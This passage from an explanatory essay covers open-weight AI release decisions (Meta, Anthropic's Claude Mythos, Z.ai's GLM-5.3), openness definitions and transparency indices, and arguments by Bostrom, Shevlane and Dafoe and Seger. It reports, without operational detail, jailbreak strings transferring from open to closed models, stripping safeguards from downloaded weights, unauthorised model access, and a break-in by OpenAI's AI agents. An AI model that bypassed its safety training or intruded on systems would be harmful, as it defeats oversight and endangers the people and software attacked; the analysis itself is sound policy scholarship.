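Zuckerberg had kept the option of withholding weights. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing them if a model's abilities became qualitatively different and release seemed irresponsible. On 30 July 2025, in an essay on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

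In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, without releasing the weights. The model was available in Meta's app and on its website, and selected partners could try an API. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions. By August, Knight (2026) had written in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* that Meta, after appearing to abandon open-source AI, seemed ready to lead the American challenge to China's open-weight models with Muse Spark.

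Meta's caution had a safety rationale, but an API also gives it something to sell. In 2024 Zuckerberg could argue that releasing weights for free cost Meta nothing, because the company earned nothing from access to its models. That argument weakens once Meta has spent far more on models and begun to line up API customers. His public statements don't show how much safety and revenue each counted.

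### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public even through an API. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working programs that use them to break in. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic instead launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to companies that build or protect important software, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, as well as the Linux Foundation and about forty further organisations. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits to pay for their use of it. They could use the model for defensive work on Anthropic's terms, and nobody received the weights.

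Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company wanted to give trusted defenders a head start before attackers had anything similar. They report that the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure counts vulnerabilities found rather than fixed, and attackers can exploit a flaw until someone writes a patch and users install it.

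Bloomberg reported on 21 April that, despite the restriction, a few people in a private online group had been using Mythos Preview without permission through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. This resembles the LLaMA leak, except that the intruders could use the model but had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access.

Access then widened in some ways and narrowed in others. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested a newer version in May, while the public still had no access. In June Anthropic abruptly suspended access to two newer flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The South China Morning Post reports that the company cited a US government export control directive based on national security. In August Knight again counted publicly available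 Anthropic models among the best on offer, while Baptista and Chen still described Mythos 5 as restricted. By then both Anthropic and OpenAI required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages that ended with the full model available to everyone. Anthropic, by contrast, had moved towards a lasting division between models for the public and models for customers it had checked. The June suspension also showed that customers who had passed the checks could lose a model overnight because of a decision by a government that some of them could not vote for.

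### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, the Chinese developer that ended the defenders' head start, had argued against restrictions of this kind. When the company, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026, its co-founder Tang Jie said in a statement quoted by Invezz (2026) that the path to artificial general intelligence "must never be enclosed by high walls". Subscribers could use the model from 13 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, dates the public release of the weights to 16 June. Z.ai released them under the MIT licence, which it advertised as having "no regional limits" in a passage quoted by SemiAnalysis.

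Two months later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that the company admitted it would have no control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were out. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

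In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai wanted the model to be better at discovering flaws but did not intend such a large jump in its ability to exploit them.

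Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) lists it as available to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service, which started at $18 a month, whereas Knight describes a limited release to trusted partners. Both accounts would be accurate if subscribers got a filtered version and security partners got access to more of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai had already tested the model with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that these tests found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects.

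Z.ai said the model would help defenders more than a closed one could, and wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". The company had one good example in Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents after safeguards stopped American models from helping.

Z.ai announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The Italian firm noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to 25 August, possibly because Z.ai created the download page that day and opened it later. Downloads required no application. The repository record for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face marks the files as not "gated", the site's term for weights that people must request.

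The licence had changed. noze, which read the text, found it almost identical to the MIT licence. It permits using, altering, fine-tuning and selling the model, but adds one condition. The condition applies to businesses that let others run or fine-tune the model with real control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The condition exempts companies that build the model into a product with specific features, and those that only pass requests to somebody else's copy.

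The clause applies to perhaps a few dozen of the world's largest technology companies. It might do some good, because a large cloud provider could offer GLM-5.3 to millions of customers, and a review could check for filters. But those providers already keep logs and employ security staff, and a criminal would ignore the clause. It also gives Z.ai some power over the companies best placed to compete with its own paid service, so Z.ai may have added it as much for business reasons as for safety. noze concludes that the clause is enough to keep the licence outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights came out the same week, kept the plain MIT licence.

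### GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 compared

| | GPT-2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to full weights | 264 days | 14 days |
| Number of weights | 1.5 billion | 753 billion |
| Misuse the developer feared | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Users of the full model in the interval | Selected research partners | Paying subscribers and selected security partners |
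| Final licence | Close to MIT | Close to MIT, with a review for the largest hosts |

OpenAI waited nineteen times as long as Z.ai, with much weaker evidence of danger. In February 2019 OpenAI was imagining what people might do with fluent text, whereas Z.ai had a list of more than two thousand real flaws that its model had found. Competition probably explains some of the difference. GPT-2 had no close public rival for the first six months, but GLM-5.3 was level in general ability with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which developers could switch to at once. Z.ai's habit of publishing weights quickly also matters. It had published GLM-5.2's weights three days after offering the model to subscribers, so its concern about hacking added eleven days to the wait for GLM-5.3.

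OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 also gave outsiders more usable information than Z.ai's delay did. OpenAI published its partners' findings, including ones that made GPT-2 look worse, and updated its report during the release. Z.ai's model card describes at length how the company ran its benchmarks but gives no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation. The day after the release, Cornelißen (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders could not tell what the delay had achieved. Fasano and colleagues later found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get around. They work for a competitor, but it published its attack method and success rates.

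Two weeks of strengthening could do only a limited amount for the published model. ChinaTechNews lists three protections that Z.ai had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy, so the weeks of hosted access tested a better-protected model than the one Z.ai was about to publish.

Much of GLM-5.3 was also already public. Z.ai made it by further training the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download since June. Outsiders lacked Z.ai's training exercises and, in most cases, its computing power, so they could not easily have made the same improvements. But a well-funded group could have started on them before the delay began. A developer that assesses an open-weight model only as it stands on release day will miss improvements that others could make by training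 it further, even with methods that nobody has invented yet.

The final release of GPT-2 could run on one good graphics card. GLM-5.3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes uncompressed and 217 in its most compressed form, which loses a good deal of quality. Cornelißen estimates that a computer costing a little over €10,000 could barely hold a moderately compressed copy. He doubts that the release helped attackers as much as the headlines implied, since anyone with such a machine could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. He seems to give too little weight to the fact, which he mentions himself, that the owners of hosted models can refuse requests and close accounts.

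There is little sign in either case that staging altered the final decision. OpenAI's Cornell results favoured release, and by then replications had made withholding the model almost pointless. Z.ai named its date in advance and kept to it, though it had not announced the licence at launch and settled that in the interval. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. OpenAI had said something similar about GPT-2 in 2019. Five weeks is a short time, though, to discover an attack and trace it to a particular model.

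The delay to gpt-oss is the most convincing of the three, because OpenAI tested what a hostile user could make the model do by modifying its weights, and published the results before releasing them. Even in that case, the results supported release. No developer in this history is known to have promised a model's weights, tested the model in stages and then cancelled the release because of the test results. Some may have privately decided against releasing a model for that reason before promising its weights.

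## What systems called open disclose: definitions and audits

Meta and DeepSeek described their models as open source but did not release the training data. Whether that description was fair depends on what the term requires. Several groups have defined it, but they disagree about which parts of a system a developer must release and whether openness is a yes-or-no question or a matter of degree.

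### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the 1998 software definition, published a separate definition for AI. It starts from free software's four freedoms to use, study, modify and share. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to provide three things:

- the weights and any other learned settings
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system
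- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The same list applies to a developer who claims only to offer "open source weights", so nobody can meet the definition by making a narrower claim.

Data information covers where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. It does not always include the data itself. The Initiative argues in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche, because laws often let developers train on medical records or copyrighted text but not pass them on. It also argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data.

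Critics reply that the data works much like source code because weights encode statistical patterns in it, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026). A post on the Initiative's own forum, in the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, argued that openness lags furthest in datasets and that a definition that is vague about them risks being "toothless". It also warned that a single yes-or-no definition gives corporate lobbyists one obvious target.

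Much of this quarrel arises because the sides are thinking about different freedoms. The Initiative's case is good for modifying a model, since most people start from the weights, but weaker for studying one. The Initiative agrees that training data matters for study, and an outsider who has only a description of the data cannot check that the description is accurate or search the data for a particular person's records.

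The compromise has also left open source AI in a niche. While the Initiative was drafting the definition, volunteers checked a number of models against it. Five passed, including T5, an older Google model, and OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. In August 2026 Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data information the definition asks for. If developers won't even describe their data fully, a stricter definition would have excluded few more of the models that businesses use. Mozilla seems to have confused the AI definition with the one from 1998, whose ten conditions it printed under this finding even though they do not mention training data.

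### Grading a release

Anyone could download BLOOM, but its licence banned some uses, so an all-or-nothing definition of openness puts it in the same category as a model that nobody can download. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts releases into three classes, using a list of 17 components that the OECD later borrowed.

| Class | What the developer must release |
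|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and summaries of the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data, and any supporting tools |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and weights saved partway through training |

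White and colleagues call this scale "completeness" and reserve "openness" for the licence. Every component needs an open licence except training datasets, which may have any licence or none. A single restrictive licence on a required component disqualifies the whole release. BLOOM therefore gets no class, while DeepSeek's R1, whose training data is still secret, reached Class III in January 2025, as Smith and colleagues note.

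Irene Solaiman, first author on OpenAI's report on GPT-2, proposed a scale of access in 2023. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) quotes its six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud-based or API access, downloadable access, and fully open. White and colleagues point out that BLOOM counts as open on this scale because licence restrictions do not disqualify a model.

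Of these schemes, only Solaiman's gives staged access its own level. The level fits a little awkwardly, because staging is a process and the other levels describe a model at a given time. GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 both began with staged access and later became fully downloadable.

### The four G7 labels

On 29 May 2026, digital ministers from the G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, adopted a non-binding shared vocabulary for openness in AI at a meeting in Paris. The Open Source Initiative (2026) spent three months helping to draft it. The text describes openness as a spectrum and defines four labels, all for AI that a developer releases free of charge.

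| G7 label | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Released | Released | Released in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Released | Released | Released, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; the developer must then give information about the missing data | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Released | Not required | Not required | Open source |
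| Weights Available AI | Released | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by commercial purpose, geography or type of use |

An open source licence here is one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions. The G7's definition of deployment code also includes whatever makes a system work with standard software for running models.

The G7 glossary closely follows the Open Source Initiative's wording on what information can replace missing data. But it excuses a developer from publishing data only when sharing is impossible, so a company that withholds data to keep it from competitors could not use the "Open Source AI" label. The glossary is less clear about how much information the developer has to provide instead. It introduces the details with "This must should include", so a developer could argue that they are only recommended.

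Applying the labels to four models shows how they work.

| Model | What the developer released | Licence | G7 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Weights, code and training data | Open source | Open Source AI with Open Data |
| gpt-oss | Weights and code for running them | Apache 2.0 | Open Weights AI |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights that standard software can run | Close to MIT, with a security review for the largest hosts | Weights Available AI |
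| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing to download | Anthropic's terms for selected organisations | None |

RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* lists OLMo among the models that come with data, code and weights. However, the G7 asks for an open source licence on everything, and White and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the licences approved by the Open Source Initiative did not include those designed for data. OLMo therefore qualifies only if the G7's wording is read to allow data licences that grant the same freedoms, which seems to be what the ministers intended.

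GLM-5.3 gets the lowest label only because of its security-review clause. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has the plain MIT licence, counts as Open Weights AI. Most users are allowed to do the same things with either model. The lowest label also covers much harsher terms. Gabriel Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University, notes in a talk for the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) that the Llama 4 licence has a clause against use in the European Union.

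Claude Mythos Preview has no label because all four G7 labels apply only to models whose developers have released the weights. The labels therefore don't distinguish between a model that a few dozen vetted organisations can use, one that anybody can use through an API, and one that nobody outside the developer can use. GLM-5.3 also had no label until Z.ai released its weights.

Staged access to weights is harder to classify because the text doesn't specify whether a developer has to release them to everyone. The first LLaMA was free to approved researchers for non-commercial use. It could fit the wording of "Weights Available AI", even though most people had no lawful way to get its weights. To compare Anthropic's choices with Z.ai's, a government would need Solaiman's levels to describe who can access a model and the G7's labels to describe what comes with it.

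In the week the ministers published the labels, RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, applied them to a sample of 68 models. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI, 20 as Weights Available AI and none as Open Source AI. This is partly because RedMonk left out OLMo and a similar model, Pythia, which it considered not particularly competitive. Some developers in the sample came close. IBM, for example, documents its training in detail but does not publish the code. RedMonk concludes that the G7 has in effect retired the term "open source AI" in favour of "open weights", and thinks this could be the best outcome for everyone.

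### Checking the claims

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, had already checked such claims in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), which surveyed more than 45 text and image generators whose makers called them open. They examined each system on 14 dimensions, including training data, documentation, licence and means of access. *MusGO* (2025), a similar framework for music generators, explains that each dimension can be rated closed, partial or fully open.

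Many of the systems were "open weight" at best. OpenUK's *State of Open* (2024), which summarises the survey, lists widespread open-washing as its first finding. The label can save developers money as well as earn them goodwill, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open source models from certain duties.

The researchers' project has since grown into the European Open Source AI Index. An August 2025 article on the index's site traces the open-washing of language models to 2018, when Google marketed BERT as open source. If that is right, Meta popularised the loose use of "open source" with Llama 2 but did not start it.

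Scoring each part separately lets someone who needs the training data look up whether a model comes with it, without relying on an overall mark. But the survey covered only systems that claimed to be open, so it cannot show how they compare with closed ones. The term "open-washing" also suggests an intention to mislead, which a list of missing parts can't establish.

Carelessness probably explains some of the gaps. Toscano searched Hugging Face for "open" and "open source", collected records of about 20,000 models, and found that nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence. The percentage is rough because the search also returned some models that didn't belong in the sample. Without a licence, users cannot easily tell what they may do with a model, and none of the four G7 labels applies. Toscano says it is unclear whether developers leave licences out on purpose. But a company trying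 to look open would have little reason to omit one, since standard licences are free.

### Open models and transparent companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies tell the public about their own conduct and their main foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. Stanford University (2025), where several of the index's researchers work, distinguishes an open model, whose weights are public, from a transparent company, which discloses significant information about its practices.

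*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six themselves.

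The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter. But part of the fall reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

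Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that the five companies with open-weight flagship models outscored the other eight overall and in all three groups of indicators. The averages work out at about 50 and 35. But a few companies account for most of the gap, as the breakdown below shows. The last two averages are calculated from figures Wan and colleagues give for larger groups.

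| Companies | Weights of main model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI21 Labs | Public | 81 |
| DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | Public | 30 |
| Writer | Private | Just over 70 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Private | About 30 |

IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer sell mainly to businesses. Without those three, developers of open and closed models score about the same. Selling to businesses seems to predict transparency better than releasing weights does, perhaps because corporate customers ask more questions before they buy. With only 13 companies, though, either pattern could be a coincidence.

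The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to submit a report. They found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not write their own, and Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu AI, did not reply.

Releasing a model's weights reveals basic facts such as its size and architecture, which anyone can find by downloading and inspecting the files. Six of the companies with closed models, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing for disclosing facts of this kind. The files do not show what data or how much computing power the developer used, or what risks it found in testing, so a company can publish its weights and still be very secretive.

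None of these scores measures safety. A company earns the point for disclosing misuse incidents however many it had, and it can earn points for publishing a risk evaluation with alarming results. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't show whether its models are harder to misuse than those of Anthropic, which scored much lower. Disclosure helps safety indirectly, by letting outsiders check what a developer claims. But the index found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models, and a model can do well on a test simply because it has seen the questions.

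The definitions also leave out safety. The Open Source Initiative calls responsible development "a separate conversation". The G7 text mentions security vulnerabilities and dual-use concerns (that a technology can serve harmful as well as useful purposes) in its introduction, but neither affects a model's label. A model that can break into a hospital's computers would get the same label as one that can only translate recipes if their makers released the same parts under the same licence.

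### What people take "open" to mean

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, argue that definitions of open AI are too narrow because they borrow heavily from software. They collected 224,123 academic records with "open" or "openness" in the title and used a statistical method to sort them into 80 topics. From these they picked 98 concepts, such as open access and open surgery, and compared at least five published definitions of each.

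The definitions fell under three broad themes: interaction between inside and outside, freedom, and inclusiveness. Some defined openness by a property of the open thing, some by an action that openness makes possible, and some by a desired effect, such as transparency or democratisation.

A definition of openness can cover a release's properties, the actions it permits and its effects. The Open Source AI Definition and the G7 labels cover the first two by specifying which parts a developer releases and what people may do with them. They do not require any effect, so a release can meet every criterion without making anyone more accountable or letting more people take part in AI development.

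Newspapers can easily give readers a different impression of what open systems disclose. Paris and colleagues studied 223 articles published by six American, French and Chinese newspapers between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the 156 articles in English, 146 used "open source" and four used "open weight" or "open weights". The search terms may exaggerate this difference, since only one of the eleven phrases contained "weights". But journalists' explanations of openness followed a similar pattern, with 35 of 92 referring to source code, six to weights and four to data.

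These mistakes can lead readers to credit a model with benefits it doesn't offer. One article called DeepSeek's phone app "completely open-source", although the app is proprietary and only the underlying model's weights and some of its code are public. Another said OpenAI's rivals were building open source models whose training data researchers could scrutinise, but few models described as open source allow this. About two-thirds of the 223 articles mentioned a benefit to society from openness, and about a third mentioned a risk.

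People who run the models themselves are harder to mislead. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and adapt open-weight models on their own computers. The users knew what developers were withholding and argued about whether it mattered. Some insisted that a model is open source only if others can rebuild it from its code and data. Others compared weights to a program's icons, which software licences had never required to be rebuildable, and concluded that the code for running a model was enough.

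A more pragmatic group judged openness by what they could do with a model. Few of them could afford to train one from scratch, and one user called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with its weights. Restrictive licences did not bother them much, because the commercial limits were far above anything they expected to earn. Running a model on their own machines let them keep their data private and avoid unannounced changes like those that had broken one user's work with an API. One user calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the short pieces models divide text into) cost $20 in electricity at home, against $400 through the cheapest API.

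Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should apply the charge of open-washing more precisely, because nobody on this forum was hiding the missing parts and users found partly open models valuable anyway. The argument works well for these users, but they are unusually knowledgeable, and the researchers chose the threads with the most comments, which probably favours people with strong opinions. The charge makes more sense when it concerns newspaper readers, or officials deciding which models qualify for a legal exemption, because they are less likely to inspect a model's files and more likely to rely on the label.

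The forum's users also judged openness by how easily they could remove a model's safeguards, which the definitions and audits leave out. Many saw easy removal as an advantage. They complained that the safety filters on closed models were paternalistic and sought out "uncensored" versions of open-weight models for uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play. They worried little about misuse, arguing that there will always be bad actors, whatever models are available, and that restrictions could drive downloads to less trustworthy sites. Both claims may be true, but they don't show how much a capable model would help the bad actors who already exist.

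## Theoretical arguments about when openness makes AI safer

The forum users who said there would always be bad actors were making a theoretical argument that one more release changes little. Researchers have developed several theoretical arguments since 2017, some for openness and some against. The researchers reach different conclusions partly because they are discussing different practices.

### Sharing research and the race to build advanced AI

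In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly released all their source code and published freely about their methods. He did not treat model weights as a separate category, so his argument is mainly about papers and code.

Bostrom favored sharing in the short run because ideas and software cost almost nothing to copy, so sharing them lets more people use existing techniques. The effect over several years is harder to predict. If a law or a strong custom made every developer share, companies would earn less from their inventions and might spend less on research. But a single developer that chose to share would probably speed up progress. Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm over this period, as earlier automation had, and concluded that almost any kind of openness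 looks desirable in the near term.

His long-run argument concerns AI systems at least as capable as people. They raise a "control problem", which is how to make such a system do what its designers intend, and a "political problem", which is how to get whoever owns it to use it for the common good. The argument about control goes like this:

1. If all developers can use the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.
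2. Some safety work may be possible only when a system is nearly finished, and some may make the system less effective.
3. A leader with close rivals cannot stop for that work, or accept a less effective system, without losing the lead.
4. If there are many close rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom concludes that openness about science and code in the final stages could make a catastrophe more likely. He imagines that the safety work takes six months after everything else is done. A developer with a year's lead could finish that work and still be ahead, but a month's lead would be too short.

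One advantage of close competition is that a small group is less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Some people also hope that several AI systems of similar strength would hold one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, because systems built from shared code may have the same flaw, and rivalry between them would not necessarily protect people. He points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species they once lived alongside.

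He is more positive about letting outsiders look for dangers. A team gets plenty of feedback about whether its system works but much less about whether the system is safe, so the team can more easily fool itself about safety. His view of openness therefore depends on what a developer shares.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, but could tighten the race near the end |
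| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if sharing them does not give away too much else |
| Current capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust between rivals |

A developer could try to get the advantages of both openness and secrecy by sharing early and stopping later, much as Sutskever had proposed privately in 2016. But Bostrom points out that if a company can reverse its policy whenever it likes, the policy is not a credible promise to share the eventual benefits, and that promise was one of the main reasons for favouring openness.

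The argument also holds only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, and a company that is ahead might prefer to extend its lead. Openness is not the only thing that stops a developer from getting far ahead, since staff change jobs and take ideas with them. Still, the pressure Bostrom described may help explain why Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for only two weeks.

Releasing weights probably narrows the gap between a developer and its rivals more than publishing code does, because it spares rivals the cost of training. But a rival who downloads a model catches up only with that model, and the developer may already be training a better one.

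### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Bostrom was mostly worried about developers losing control of their own systems. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They set aside accidents and the economic and scientific benefits of publishing. They used "publication" to mean sharing anything from a basic idea to code or trained weights.

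They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker privately, wait for a repair and then publish, a practice known as "responsible disclosure". OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate GPT-2, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published its model, CTRL, he said such models were dangerous and that this was a reason to publish.

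Shevlane and Dafoe thought the analogy needed checking. They start from the premise that publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The same is true of defenders, but they also need an effective defence to exist, people to develop it, and a way to spread it at reasonable cost. Publication therefore improves security when attackers would have learned the secret anyway and defenders can use it to produce an affordable, widespread repair. It makes security worse when attackers learn something new that nobody can do much about.

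The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". Who they are depends on what the researchers release. An original idea may help a highly skilled team, while code helps people who could not have written it themselves. Weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

The case for publication applies well to software flaws. New flaws turn up constantly, and attackers can often find them without help. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

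Publishing a flaw helps defenders less when the flaw is hard to fix, as it is with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing nuclear research helps defenders even less, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker to protect against an attack.

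Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble the lock problem. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software patch can fix. A detector might help, but it would have to listen in on calls and would sometimes mistake real people for fakes. Attackers can also use detectors to improve their fakes. Grover's developers, who built it to write fake news, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

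They tentatively concluded that publication would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

The comparison always made software look a little better than it was, because people often fail to install patches. Seger and colleagues report that developers who build on open source software fail to apply updates more often than not. The comparison also looks somewhat different in 2026 because hacking is now one of the most feared uses of AI, and somebody can usually repair the software flaws that hackers exploit. A company can use a model that finds flaws to check its own code, so releasing one offers defenders more than releasing a voice imitator does.

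Releasing GLM-5.3 differs from disclosing a flaw. A security researcher usually reports one flaw to one software maker, who can fix it during the waiting period. GLM-5.3 can look for flaws in any program whose code it can read, including programs that nobody maintains any more. Defenders have to find and fix all of those flaws, while an attacker may need only one. Project Glasswing gave the people who could make repairs a head start, which is the most useful part of responsible disclosure. Two weeks is a reasonable time to wait for one patch, but it is very short when thousands are needed.

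The analogy is weakest when the flaw is in the AI model itself, such as a vulnerability to tricks that bypass its safety training. Researchers may not understand the model well enough to fix the problem. Seger and colleagues add that even honest users may avoid a corrected version, because safety updates to a model often restrict what it can do. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator, for example, has a reason to keep the old version.

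### Whether other kinds of access can replace public weights

Seger and colleagues used Shevlane and Dafoe's framework in their 2023 argument about releasing weights and architecture. Its main steps are:

1. Some future models could help people cause extreme harm, for example with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.
2. People with the weights can remove safeguards and add dangerous abilities, and the developer cannot take the weights back.
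3. For these models, public weights will probably help attackers more than defenders.
4. Other forms of access can provide many of the same benefits with less risk.

They concluded that developers should not open some highly capable models, at least initially. They also thought that opening AI models had done more good than harm up to then, and that 2023 models were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks.

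They were concerned partly because a model is cheap to use once somebody else has trained it. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but only 0.2 to 6 cents to answer a 750-word prompt. An attacker who needs only a handful of good answers can therefore get them without a data centre.

Releasing a model's weights can also help people attack other companies' models, even those whose weights are private. Researchers used the weights of two public models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. Similar strings also worked on three closed models, GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

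The claim about alternatives is the most original part of the argument, and the most practical.

| Benefit of public weights | Suggested alternatives | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the model | Access for vetted auditors; staged access; rewards for reporting safety failures | Developers may pick friendly auditors |
| Outsiders can build on the model and do research | Plug-ins; downloads for identified partners; an API designed for researchers | Developers' permissions determine what researchers can study |
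| More people have influence over AI | Public deliberation; democratically chosen boards; regulation | Companies may gain influence over their regulators |

These alternatives seem good enough for many specific checks, such as whether a model can help design a toxin. They work less well for problems nobody has thought of, where it helps to have many people trying many things. OpenAI once offered rewards for reports of safety failures in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but few described anything its own testers had not already noticed. People using an ordinary chatbot may not have had enough access to find more.

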